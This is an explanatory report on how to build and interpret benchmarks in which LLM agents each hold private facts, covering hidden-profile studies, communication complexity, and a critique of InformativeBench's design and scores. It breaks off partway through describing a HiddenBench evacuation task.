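# Benchmarks for LLM agents that each hold part of the information: how to build them and what the results show

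## What it means to split a task's information between agents

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs with its own prompt, conversation history and, in some tasks, set of permitted actions. Developers often run several agents as a team, and in some teams each agent holds facts that the others lack. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives about the smallest possible example. One agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. Neither can tell alone whether the two types match, but once one agent names its type, the other can.

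The content of the messages matters. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only two connector types, both equally common, and the type delivered is independent of the type ordered. If each agent sends its estimate of the probability that the connectors match, instead of the type it has seen, both agents send 50% whatever they have seen. Both estimates are correct, but neither agent learns anything from the other's.

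To measure how well agents combine facts, researchers build benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. They decide which agent gets which fact.

### The general form

The correct answer is $y = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where $n$ is the number of agents and agent $i$ sees only $x_i$. In this report, a task splits its information if no single $x_i$ determines $y$ but all of them together do. In the connector case, $f$ equals 1 when $x_1 = x_2$ and 0 otherwise, so an agent that sees only $x_1$ can't tell whether $y$ is 0 or 1.

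In most tasks, every agent also receives some common information. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) represent a task as a description, a list of possible answers, a set of information visible to everyone and, for each agent, a set visible only to that agent. An item in the common set is a shared fact, and an item that only one agent receives is a private fact.

One agent's information can sometimes settle the answer by chance. If the task is to find the largest of some numbers between 0 and 99, an agent that holds a 99 can answer alone. The condition that no agent can do this holds for most inputs to such a task but fails for a few, which the designer has to remove or accept.

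In some tasks, even the pooled facts leave some doubt, as when several agents each read an unreliable sensor. Chu and Shen's notation covers these tasks by treating the answer as a random outcome $Y$, with shared information $S$ and private evidence $U_1, \dots, U_n$, and measuring the remaining uncertainty with conditional entropy $H$. An agent on its own has uncertainty $H(Y \mid S, U_i)$, and a team that has pooled everything has $H(Y \mid S, U_1, \dots, U_n)$. Communication can help only to the extent that the second figure is lower than the first. With two equally common connector types, each agent alone has one bit of uncertainty and the pair together has none.

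This definition does not require an agent to notice that it is missing something. The agent holding the connector order can see that it needs the delivery. In other tasks, an agent's own facts point firmly to a wrong answer, and these tasks turn out to be much harder.

### Debate, division of labour and bargaining

Much research on teams of language models concerns debate, in which several agents receive the same question and material, answer separately, then criticise one another's answers. Debate may catch slips of reasoning. But every agent starts with all of $x_1, \dots, x_n$, so one sufficiently good agent could solve the task alone, and no message contains a fact that its reader lacked. Babu and colleagues think that debate and similar methods work well when agents share most of the available information. When each agent holds private facts, the agents also have to work out what is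 missing and whom to ask for it.

Dividing the work among agents is different from dividing the information. Some well-known systems give their agents job titles such as manager or coder and pass the work along a fixed chain, but those agents may all have access to the same files. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SILO-BENCH* that job titles confound the measurement, because an agent's reasoning then depends on its persona as well as on what the other agents tell it. In their benchmark, all the agents have the same job and differ only in their data. Real teams can split both the work and the information, which is one reason to separate the two in a test.

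In bargaining, the agents want different outcomes, and withholding a fact may be a good strategy. A low score could then mean either that the agents were unable to pool their facts or that they chose not to. Giving every agent the same goal removes this ambiguity, because leaving out a decisive fact is then a mistake. Conflicts of interest also affect how well people pool facts. *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* compared discussion groups with information markets, where participants trade on what they believe the answer to be. Groups combined scattered facts better than markets when nobody had a conflict of interest, but markets did better when somebody had one.

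### Why working systems have split information

Sometimes the facts belong to different people. When two assistants arrange a meeting for their owners, each can read only its own owner's calendar, and the owners may prefer to keep their calendars private from each other's assistants. Companies also split information on purpose, giving one agent access to billing records and another access to email, so that an error or a break-in at one agent does not expose both.

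Giving agents separate tools also splits the information between them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives the example of a computer system failure in which one agent monitors the network logs, another the hardware sensors and another the software exceptions. The cause becomes clear only to someone who has all three sources. The paper gives a medical case that needs several specialists as another example of the same structure.

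Liu and colleagues start from the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Data that exceeds the window has to be divided among several agents. They concede that some windows now hold millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read), but point out that the computation needed for attention, the operation that relates every token to every other, grows with the square of the text's length, and that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. This is probably the least durable of the reasons for splitting information, because longer windows and more efficient processing would weaken it. Limits on access would remain, since improving a model doesn't give it permission to read another person's calendar.

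### Hidden profiles in human groups

Psychologists studied split information decades before language models existed. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, put students at Miami University into groups of four and asked each group to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of sixteen items, such as hobbies, grades and views on dormitory visiting hours. Other students had rated the items beforehand as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive items, and B and C had four each.

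In one condition every member read everything. In the split conditions each member read ten of the sixteen items about each candidate, eight that the whole group read and two that nobody else in the group did. Stasser and Titus chose the private items so that A would look poor to each reader. In what they called the consensus version, the items fell like this:

| Candidate | Full profile (positive / neutral / negative) | What each member read |
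|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 4 |
| B | 4 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 |
| C | 4 / 8 / 4 | 1 / 8 / 1 |

If an option's score is its positive items minus its negative ones, A scores 4 and B scores 0 on the full profile, but A scores −2 and B scores 3 on each member's own sheet. Each member holds a different two of A's eight positive items, so the group can discover that A is better if the members mention them. This arrangement is called a hidden profile, in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and the private facts, once combined, show the right one.

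Another version divided the negative items about C as well as those about B, so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. Stasser and Titus expected the disagreement to make the discussion more thorough. In all conditions, they warned participants that their descriptions might be incomplete and that other members might have information they lacked.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information. The engineered disagreement did not help, as 12% of those groups chose A compared with 24% in the consensus version, though the difference is not statistically significant. The seven split groups that chose A all happened to include at least two members who had preferred A before the discussion. Discussion mostly strengthened members' existing preferences. In the consensus version, individual support for B rose from 61% before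 the discussion to 75% afterwards.

Stasser and Titus explain this with what they call biased sampling. People mention only some of what they know, and an item known to all four members has four chances of coming up, while a private item has only one. Suppose, for illustration, that each member mentions each item they know with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A shared item then comes up with probability $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 0.76, and a private item with probability 0.3. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already favour, so they leave out items that count against that candidate.

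The memory tests fit this account. After the discussion, members of the split groups remembered more of the winning candidate's good points than before, although most of them had read those points at the start. Their recall of the winner's bad points, which other members could have told them about, did not rise significantly.

Stasser and Titus call A "best" only in the sense that the group's information, on balance, supports it. A student who thinks visiting hours outweigh everything else can choose B without making a logical error, and 17% of the fully informed groups did not choose A. The connector task, by contrast, has a correct answer that does not depend on how someone weighs the information.

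The result has held up across many hidden-profile studies, 65 of which Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*, groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. It is unclear from the summary whether "eight times" compares probabilities or odds, which can differ widely. In Stasser and Titus's own data, the ratio of probabilities is about 4.6 and the ratio of odds is about 22. Babu and colleagues report from the same meta-analysis that groups spent far more of their discussion on information everyone had than on information only one member had.

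*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave group members identical preferences and paid them for good decisions. Most groups still chose the inferior option, so a lack of motivation doesn't seem to explain the failure. The main cause was faulty memory. Members usually corrected each other's mistakes about shared facts, but when someone misremembered a private fact, nobody else could correct it.

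If forgetting fully explained the effect, the effect should largely disappear when language models replace the students, because an agent's private facts can stay in its prompt, word for word, for the whole conversation. Li and colleagues adapted the design for language models in a benchmark named HiddenBench, which makes it possible to check this.

### Counting the bits

The other source of these benchmarks is theoretical computer science. In *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*, Yao (1979) imagined two people who each know one whole number, $i$ and $j$ respectively, and want to compute a function $f(i, j)$ by sending each other bits, one at a time. The communication complexity of $f$ is the number of bits the best possible procedure needs in the worst case. It doesn't count the computation each person does alone.

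If the question is whether $i + j$ is odd, the first person needs to send only one bit, indicating whether $i$ is odd, no matter how large the numbers are. The second person can then work out the answer. Hicks (2012), in lecture notes titled *Deterministic Communication*, counts two bits for a similar parity problem because the second person also sends back the result.

Finding a maximum shows how this carries over to agents. Give one agent the list 14, 88, 3 and another the list 41, 97, 5, and ask for the largest number overall. The first agent only needs to send 88, its largest number. The second compares it with its own largest, 97, and answers 97. The message would be no longer if each list held a million numbers, because its length depends only on how large the numbers can get. *Bit Complexity of Breaking and Achieving Symmetry in Chains and Rings* (Dinitz, Moran and Rajsbaum, 2007)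 gives the number of bits needed as $\log_2 M$, rounded up, for numbers from 0 to $M - 1$. With $M = 1024$, that is ten bits. Fewer would not be enough, because if the second agent holds only zeros, the answer is the first agent's largest number, and the messages must be different for each of the 1,024 values it could take.

Liu and colleagues' Silo-Bench includes this task. A program draws random whole numbers, splits them into equal lists, one per agent, and records the true maximum. With $n$ agents, $n - 1$ of them can each send one number to the remaining agent, the collector. Because Silo-Bench requires every agent to give the answer, the collector must then send the result back.

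Other functions need more communication. Hicks describes how two parties can find the median of their combined numbers, which all lie between 1 and $n$. They pick the midpoint of the range, tell each other how many of their numbers lie above and below it, keep the half that must contain the median and repeat. This takes on the order of $(\log n)^2$ bits. Unlike finding the maximum, it also takes several rounds of exchange, because each new midpoint depends on the previous counts.

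The connector check tests whether two things are equal. With two connector types, one bit is enough for one agent to know. But suppose the agents must confirm that two long specifications are identical, each written as a string of $n$ bits. One agent can send its whole string and get a one-bit reply, for a total of $n + 1$ bits. Without randomness, no procedure does substantially better, according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, because the number of bits needed grows in proportion to $n$. If the agents may use random choices and accept a small risk of error, a constant number of bits is enough. So two tasks that look equally simple in a prompt, "find the largest" and "check that these match", can require very different amounts of communication.

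Liu and colleagues build directly on Yao's idea and sort their tasks by how fast the necessary communication grows with the number of agents. This is useful for a benchmark because the minimum amount of communication doesn't depend on which model is being tested. A team that exchanges less than the minimum and still gets the answer right was lucky or had an easy input.

The theory assumes, though, that the parties make no mistakes and that they have agreed on a procedure, including who speaks first, before they see their numbers. Dinitz and colleagues show that when two parties run the same program and nothing fixes in advance which of them starts, working out which one holds the larger number takes at least 17 bits for $M = 1024$, compared with the ten that are enough when the order is agreed. Agents that share a model and a prompt are in roughly that position, and they often have to invent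 their procedure in the same conversation in which they carry it out.

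## Choosing the kind of task

A benchmark designer has to decide what the agents should produce from their combined facts. Most existing benchmarks require one of four things: a fact that another agent holds, the result of a calculation, a choice among options, or a set of actions that fit together. The same private calendars could be used for all four. Suppose each agent can read only its owner's calendar, and two of the owners are Ana and Ben.

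| Kind of task | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | Ana's agent finds out when Ben sees the dentist | The right time |
| Computing on divided data | The agents work out how many appointments must go so that none of Ana's overlaps with any of Ben's | The right number |
| Choosing among options | The agents pick one of three weeks for a trip, and each knows different drawbacks of each week | The week with the fewest drawbacks overall |
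| Agreeing on actions | The agents enter a meeting in both calendars | The same free slot in both |

Agents can fail at each of these for different reasons, so the choice of task limits what a low score can mean.

### Finding a fact that someone else holds

In an information-seeking task, the answer is a fact, or a few facts, that other agents hold. The agent that receives the question has to work out who might know, ask them in a way they can answer, and notice when a reply is incomplete.

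*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces a benchmark of this kind, PeopleJoin. It starts from an existing collection of databases with questions and known answers, and turns each database into a fictitious organisation of 2 to 20 people, each with one document, usually a table or half of one. One person asks a question, and that person's agent can search short descriptions of the colleagues and message any of them. A language model plays each colleague.

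They also made the facts harder to find. In each organisation they split one table in half between two people. Some descriptions point to the wrong colleague, who can only pass on the name of the right one. They deleted one table too, so some questions have no answer and the agent should say so.

Another language model compares each answer with the reference answer and gives it 0, 50 or 100 points. One author graded 50 answers by hand and mostly agreed with the model (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The designers know which tables each question needs, so they can also check whether the agent contacted the right people.

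The best agent, using the now outdated GPT-4-turbo, averaged 54.8 points. An agent that sent the user's question once to every colleague averaged 34.6. One that contacted nobody still got 19.2, because about 9% of the questions have no answer, so an agent that gives up gets those right, and some others need only the asker's own documents. The best agent scored 87.5 on the unanswerable questions but 38.0 on those where it had to follow a referral. In a quarter of the 40 failures that Jhamtani et al. read, the agent had worded its question so badly or so narrowly that colleagues concluded they had nothing relevant.

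Some questions look like lookups but are harder. Suppose a user wants the names of all teachers in departments with a budget above a million. One colleague has the budgets, listed by department number, and another has the teachers, also listed by department number. The second colleague can't pick out the right teachers without learning from the first which departments qualify.

*Fan Out or Relay?* (Feng, 2026) compared two ways of handling such questions, on PeopleJoin and on BIRD, another collection of database questions. A coordinating agent could ask all the data owners at once, or query them one at a time and use each reply to write the next query. Asking everyone at once usually worked better when one owner held all the necessary tables. When the answer required joining two owners' tables, the agent got at most 4.3% of the questions right by asking everyone at once, and between 11.6%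 and 47.9% by asking in turn. The models included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, both from 2026, so outdated models do not explain the failures.

Two-table questions may be harder regardless of who holds the tables. Feng controlled for this on BIRD by assigning tables to owners with a rule that ignored the questions, then comparing two-table questions with each other. Asking everyone at once answered 32–44% of them when one owner held both tables and 1–4% when two owners did. In another test, on PeopleJoin, accuracy on two-owner questions fell from 23.2% to 5.1% when the coordinator still asked in turn but could not see the data that came back. A designer who puts one-owner and two-owner questions together under "finding facts" should record how many owners' data each question joins, because an average over both kinds hides the difference in accuracy.

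Information-seeking tasks usually make it obvious to agents that they are missing information. In *MASBench* (2026), where two agents answer multi-step questions from private evidence, each agent even learns from its prompt that its information is incomplete and that it must use its partner's. A team could do well on such tasks without ever volunteering a fact that nobody asked for.

### Computing on divided data

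In this kind of task, the agents calculate an answer, such as the maximum in Silo-Bench, from inputs split among them. They need to share their data without errors or omissions, agree on who calculates what, and then calculate correctly.

A program can generate the data and compute the answer, so no language model has to judge anything. The designer can produce new problems whenever the old ones may have leaked into training data. Many calculations also allow partial credit, for example when the agents find three of four items.

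The drawback is that the agents rarely have to judge what is relevant, since they know from the question that every input counts. If the inputs are short, they can send each other everything. In AsymPuzl, a 2026 puzzle environment from Cadet, Koh and Chin, two agents see complementary parts of a puzzle, and models such as GPT-5 and Claude-4.0 reliably solve it by sharing all they have in a few turns. That is sensible here, but it wouldn't work with inputs too long to send. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether communication failed, because the agents may have exchanged everything perfectly and then miscounted. To separate communication errors from reasoning errors, researchers need a full-information baseline, the score of a single agent that gets all the facts at once.

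### Choosing among options on divided evidence

In hidden profiles, such as the student president task, each agent already has enough information to form an opinion, but that opinion may be wrong. Agents therefore have to mention facts that nobody requested and change their minds when the combined evidence contradicts their opinion. On HiddenBench, Li and colleagues found 30.1% accuracy for teams and 80.7% for single agents with complete information.

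Checking the choice is easy, but a correct choice is weaker evidence than a correct number, because a team that picks at random among three options is right a third of the time. The designer also has to defend the claim that one option is best. In the student president task, the best option depended on how much weight a reader gave to each item.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) deals with both problems with a table of ratings. A program generates several options, rates each on several attributes and gives each agent some of the ratings. The agents then discuss which option to choose. During and after the discussion, each agent privately reports its choice and the totals it gets from the ratings it knows. Suppose an agent starts with ratings of 4 and 2 for one option and then hears from a teammate that a third rating is 5. Its total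 should rise from 6 to 11. If it still reports 6, it has not used the message, even if it later picks the right option. The drawback of this precision is that the task comes close to computing on divided data, since agents weigh the ratings only by adding them.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead built the decisions in *TeamGym* from real contracts, company filings, biomedical papers and software. For each decision, they looked for a set of facts that supports the right answer only when no fact is missing. Language models checked much of this, so the sets may contain some errors. Some answers are numbers or written text, so TeamGym overlaps with the computing tasks and needs a language model as judge for part of its scoring.

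The facts in each set were given out in three ways. One model received all of them, each member of a team received one, or each member received a long document containing its fact. Averaged over eight models, dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and putting them in long documents lowered it by another 19.9. So a decision task that starts from raw documents partly tests search, and a designer who wants to study only the discussion should give each agent its facts directly.

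None of these benchmarks requires the agents to carry out what they decided, apart from some software repairs in TeamGym.

### Agreeing on actions

In the last kind of task, agents must coordinate their actions. *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes* is a video game in which one player sees a bomb and another has the manual for defusing it. *GPTNT* (2026) uses it to test pairs of agents in real time, and the agents can coordinate only through language. Other researchers have had two agents solve a maze together.

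*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses meeting scheduling as its task. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots, and five meetings arrive one after another, each for three of the agents. The participants exchange messages, then each separately enters the meeting in its calendar. The meeting counts only if all three chose the same slot and all earlier meetings are still consistent. An agent may have to move an errand to make room, which carries a penalty that only it can see.

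The seven tested models scheduled between about 77% and 93% of their meetings. A solver that sees every calendar finds the least disruptive schedule, so Zou and colleagues can also measure how much disruption the agents could have avoided. When some errands were more disruptive to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick both scheduled about 77% of meetings, but avoidable disruption averaged 1.49 per game for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.24 for Llama, on a scale where moving one errand counts as 1 to 3. This measure leaves out meetings that the agents failed to schedule. Different models played in the same games, so each model's results depend partly on its partners.

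In a scheduling task, a team can agree on a slot without anyone knowing much about the others' calendars, because one agent can keep proposing times until nobody objects. Success therefore shows that the agents' actions were compatible, but not that they pooled their facts. One of the other kinds of task is better for testing that. Whether repeated proposals work depends on what share of the possible schedules satisfies everyone's constraints, and Zou and colleagues grade a task as harder when that share is smaller. With 16 slots and 5 meetings, there are 524,160 ways to give each meeting its own slot.

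### How InformativeBench hides facts in conversations

*Autonomous Agents for Collaborative Task under Information Asymmetry* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, June 2024) introduces InformativeBench, a benchmark with both fact-finding and computing tasks. It also introduces iAgents, a system in which each person has an agent that can read only that person's chat messages. To solve a task, two people's agents talk to each other for at most ten turns and then give an answer.

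Two of the five datasets hide a "needle", a piece of information that the agents have to find. For Needle in the Persona, the researchers took two unrelated conversations from an existing collection, say one between Alice and Bob and one between Charlie and Dave. They invented a trait for Alice and Dave to share, such as a love of mystery novels, and rewrote both conversations to mention it. Bob's agent and Charlie's agent have to find out which hobby Alice and Dave each enjoy alone. The dataset has 100 such questions.

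The novels example is weak because Bob's agent could probably answer it without talking to anyone. In the conversation that Bob's agent can read, Alice talks about making burgers, running, video games and mystery novels, and the novels are the obvious guess for a solitary hobby. Another question, from those where Alice and Dave disagree, is about a fantasy series that Alice enjoys and Dave is indifferent to. If Alice mentions only one fantasy series, her friend's agent can name it straight away. Liu, Wang and colleagues do not report how well one agent does alone, so it's unclear how many questions have this problem.

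FriendsTV is much larger. It uses the script of the whole first season of the sitcom *Friends*, with 140 characters, and treats any two who speak to each other as connected, which gives 588 relationships. The researchers had GPT-4 label who is listening to each line, checked the labels, and copied each line into separate one-to-one messages, so a line that two characters speak to two others becomes four messages. This gives each character a kind of chat history, with nearly 70,000 messages in all.

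The questions come from FriendsQA, an earlier set of questions that people wrote about the show. GPT-4 merges two questions about the same scene that involve different characters. For example, one question was where a blackout happened, and another was which character feared for a grandmother during it. GPT-4 turned them into a single question about who is concerned for their family while much of Manhattan is without power. The merged question is meant to require both original answers, but this one already contains the first, Manhattan. The agent still has to find the right scene among thousands of messages and name the person.

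### The Schedule questions, with an example by hand

The other three datasets each have 30 questions that require computing an answer from people's daily schedules. A program fills each person's day with activities in half-hour units. GPT-4 then writes conversations in which friends tell each other their plans, and the agents read these conversations instead of the schedules.

In the Easy questions, the agents find the smallest number of activities to delete from two people's schedules so that nothing overlaps. In the Medium questions, they find the longest activity on six people's schedules. The paper's overview describes the Hard task as finding the longest free period that six people share, but the actual question asks for all the shared free periods, and answers are scored on that basis.

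Ana's and Ben's calendars are enough to try all three. In this example, the day runs from 9:00 to 17:00 and each agent sees one column.

| Ana | Ben |
|---|---|
| 9:00–10:30 budget review | 10:00–11:30 dentist |
| 11:00–12:00 yoga | 12:00–12:30 lunch |
| 13:00–15:00 workshop | 14:00–16:00 rehearsal |

For the Easy question, three pairs of activities overlap: the budget review and the dentist, yoga and the dentist, and the workshop and the rehearsal. Deleting the dentist removes the first two overlaps, and deleting either the workshop or the rehearsal removes the third, so the answer is 2. An agent that counts overlapping pairs will answer 3 and score zero, even if it received Ben's whole schedule without a mistake.

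For the Medium question, the workshop and the rehearsal both last two hours, so the correct answer contains both. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the named activities that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct activities that the agents named):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the Hard question, the common free periods are 12:30–13:00 and 16:00–17:00. The score is the amount of time covered by both the agents' answer and the correct answer, divided by the amount covered by at least one of them.

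If the agents exchange no messages, Ana's agent answers from her calendar alone. On the Easy question it can only guess. On the Medium question it names the workshop, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. On the Hard question it lists all three and a half hours of Ana's free time, which include the correct hour and a half, so it scores 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. The real questions involve more people, so these scores would normally be lower, but partial credit still makes the three levels hard to compare.

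### What the 2024 models scored

The table gives all the published scores for the full iAgents system, in per cent.

| Dataset (metric) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet (spring 2024) | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule Easy (exact number) | 56.67 | 36.67 | 43.33 | 26.67 |
| Schedule Medium (F1) | 51.00 | 18.00 | 17.44 | 22.33 |
| Schedule Hard (overlap) | 22.80 | 12.25 | 18.66 | 14.40 |
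| Needle in the Persona (accuracy) | 64.00 | 51.00 | 50.00 | 40.00 |
| FriendsTV (accuracy) | 57.94 | 35.71 | 34.13 | 28.57 |

Each level of Schedule has its own metric, so GPT-4's scores, which change little at first and then sharply, don't form a difficulty curve. Its 22.80% average overlap could come from getting about a quarter of the questions perfect or from getting every question slightly right. Claude Sonnet scored a little higher on Hard than on Medium, which might reflect a real strength or just the more generous scoring on Hard.

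The number of people also increases from two to six, but only two agents talk in the Hard example that the paper prints. Alice's agent has read Alice's conversations with Bob and Charlie, and Dave's agent has read Dave's with Emily and Franklin. Each agent begins with three people's schedules, and the two could pool everything in one exchange. From Easy to Hard, the calculation changes and the amount of data grows, but the communication problem stays nearly the same. To measure the effect of team size, a designer would have to keep the question and the metric fixed and change only the number of agents that hold the data.

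The printed example also suggests that some Hard questions may not be answerable from the conversations alone. Charlie mentions meditating from 7:00 but not for how long, and Dave mentions lunch at 13:00 but not when it ends. The answer shown has free periods starting at 9:00 and 13:30, which an agent could only reach by guessing how long people meditate and eat. GPT-4 apparently left out some end times when it turned the schedules into conversations. If this happened often, even an agent that read every conversation would score well below 100%, and some of the low Hard scores would not be due to poor collaboration. A full-information baseline would have shown whether this was the case, but the paper has none.

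With only 30 questions per level, the scores are also imprecise. GPT-4's 56.67% on Easy is 17 correct answers out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 73%. FriendsTV lists 222 questions, but every published score is a multiple of 1/126 (GPT-4's 57.94% is 73/126), so the runs probably covered only 126 of them. GPT-4's headline average of 50.48% is hard to interpret because it combines exact-answer scores, F1 scores and time overlaps.

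### What planning, memory and extra conversations added

iAgents has three parts that are meant to help the agents exchange facts. InfoNav is a planning aid. Before the conversation starts, each agent writes down the facts it will need and marks them all as unknown. For the Medium question above, the plan might read "Ana's longest activity: unknown; Ben's longest activity: unknown". Before each message, the agent checks which facts are still missing, asks about them and fills in the replies. At the end, the two agents compare their plans, discard facts that conflict and answer from the rest.

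The second part is a memory for chat histories too long to fit in a prompt. It has two forms. One stores the original messages, which the agent can search for exact matches. The other, which Liu, Wang and colleagues call fuzzy memory, stores summaries of whole conversations and retrieves those closest in meaning to the agent's query.

The third part is recursive communication, which lets an agent pause its conversation and start another. If Alice's agent asks Bob's agent something that Bob doesn't know, Bob's agent can ask Charlie's.

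The researchers removed one part at a time and ran GPT-3.5 again. A dash means they did not use that part for that dataset.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Needle in the Persona | FriendsTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full iAgents | 36.67 | 18.00 | 12.25 | 51.00 | 35.71 |
| Without InfoNav | 10.00 | 3.56 | 7.34 | 39.00 | 34.92 |
| Without recursive communication | – | – | – | 48.00 | 23.02 |
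| Without fuzzy memory | – | – | – | – | 29.37 |
| Without exact-match memory | – | – | – | – | 33.33 |

InfoNav helped most on Schedule Easy, where correct answers fell from 11 to 3 without it. Removing it lowered scores by 14.4 points on Schedule Medium, 4.9 on Schedule Hard and 12.0 on Needle in the Persona. The paper's text gives a range of 15% to 26% for these four datasets, which doesn't match its table. On FriendsTV the drop was 0.8 points, which is a single question if the runs did cover 126 questions. Correct answers on FriendsTV fell by 16 without recursive communication, 8 without fuzzy memory and 3 without exact-match memory.

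Planning matters for Schedule, while retrieval matters for *Friends*. In Schedule, each agent has all its conversations in the prompt, so it has nothing to search. But the exchange can go wrong, because the agents need every activity from every person and one missing item can change the answer. With a list of blanks, an agent can see that it hasn't yet heard about, for example, Franklin's afternoon. Without the list, GPT-3.5 agents tended to repeat questions or thank each other.

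A *Friends* question needs only a fact or two, so the list is short and easy to keep in mind. But the fact is in one scene among tens of thousands of messages, and quite possibly in the history of a character whose agent isn't in the conversation. Even if an agent knows that "who was worried" is still blank, it can't fill the blank unless the search returns that scene. Recursive communication lets the agents reach other characters' histories, which probably explains why it made the largest difference.

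This explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it only in part. Memory was switched off for Schedule, so nobody measured its effect there, and the datasets differ in much more than the amount of text. TeamGym's comparison is cleaner because Park and colleagues kept the decisions and facts the same and changed only whether the facts came with surrounding documents. Adding the documents lowered performance by 19.9 points, which is good evidence that retrieval is a separate difficulty, and this result comes from much newer models.

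Liu, Wang and colleagues also read the plans that GPT-4 agents wrote. Sometimes an agent marked a fact as solved but filled it in as unknown, an error they call "fake solved". This happened to 3.49% of the listed facts when the final answer was right and 5.40% when it was wrong. Far more often, agents left facts unfilled. They filled in 84.75% of the facts on their lists when the final answer was right and 67.23% when it was wrong. Fake solutions are therefore too rare to explain most of the failures. The unfilled facts might explain them, although a hard question could equally cause both the unfilled facts and the wrong answer.

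### Renamed characters and vaguer messages

A model may remember the plot of a sitcom as well known as *Friends* from its training data, so an agent could answer a FriendsTV question without asking anyone. To test for this, Liu, Wang and colleagues renamed the main characters, changing Rachel to Alice, for example. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 35.71% to 32.54%, a difference of four questions if the test had 126 questions.

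They conclude that the agents reason to some extent from the information they receive, and the small drop fits that. But renaming the characters leaves the plot intact, so a model that recognises the blackout episode could still work out who is who. A more direct test would have been to ask the model the questions without the script and count the correct answers. Any benchmark that uses public material needs that check. The Schedule tasks largely avoid the problem because their data is randomly generated.

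In another experiment, the agents were prompted to protect their users' privacy. They began writing "somebody" and "somewhere" in place of names, and accuracy fell to 30.95%, about six fewer correct answers than before. The agents could still read all of their users' messages, and only what they wrote to each other changed. The paper doesn't measure how much private information they still revealed, so it doesn't show how much privacy improved as accuracy fell. Zou and colleagues' CalBench measures task performance and also estimates what each agent could infer about the others' calendars.

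### No scores for newer models

Nobody seems to have published InformativeBench results for newer models. The *iAgents* project page lists support for models from several more developers but gives no new scores. All four models in the results table are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

The closest recent evidence is CalBench, where current models schedule most of their meetings. That result can't be compared directly with Schedule Hard, because three agents looking for one common slot have an easier job than two agents that must list every free period of six people. Rerunning InformativeBench itself would take only about 30,000 input tokens per task. It would be worth giving all the conversations to a single agent first, to find out how many of the Hard questions can be answered at all.

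## Dividing the facts so that no agent can answer alone

After choosing a task, the designer decides which agent gets which fact. In a valid split, all the facts together settle the answer, no agent's share settles it alone, and an agent with no facts can't guess it from general knowledge. If the facts together don't settle the answer, a low team score may only mean that the task is too hard or that its answer key is wrong. If either of the other two conditions fails, a team can score well without sharing anything.

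Before any agents talk to each other, the designer can test all three by asking a single agent the question many times, changing only the facts it receives.

| Condition | What the test agent sees | Accuracy if the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable with all the facts | The question, the shared facts and every private fact | Close to 100% |
| Not solvable from one share | The question, the shared facts and one agent's private facts, repeated for each agent | At chance or below |
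| Not guessable | The question and the possible answers | Near chance |

As with FriendsTV, the third test matters most for benchmarks built from public material. *MASBench* adapts its multi-step questions from HotpotQA, an older collection based on Wikipedia. One example asks whether Elara Vance or Rhys Calder has won more of two awards. Both the people and the awards appear to be invented. One agent's evidence lists Vance's three wins, and the other's lists Calder's four. No model can know the answer in advance, but one that guesses between the two names will be right about half the time.

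In a hidden profile, the one-share test can't replace the third test. The shared facts can mislead an agent that would otherwise have guessed the correct answer, so a task can pass the one-share test even though an agent could guess its answer without those facts.

If a language model divides an existing text among the agents, someone should also check that it hasn't lost or invented any facts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, had GPT-4o split patient descriptions by type of clinical information, then read 50 of the splits themselves and found no such errors. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. They also separate questions that can be answered from the shared information alone from those that need private evidence. A good score on the first group is not evidence that the agents pooled their information.

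Designers sometimes break the second condition on purpose. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose how many agents receive enough evidence to answer alone. If one agent in five does, that agent starts out right, and the experiment measures whether it can persuade the others. This is reasonable to study, but it tests persuasion more than pooling information.

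### The evacuation task

HiddenBench, which Li and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, is a good example because its construction is well documented. In one of its tasks, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill after heavy rain.

All four agents receive seven shared facts. A bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. West City has hotels with supplies, and East Town offers shelter and volunteers. The school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. From these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

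Each agent also has one private fact.

| Agent | Private fact | Route that still seems open without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | The bridge to West City |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water | The bridge to West City |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading for the tunnel | The tunnel to East Town |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | The tunnel to East Town |

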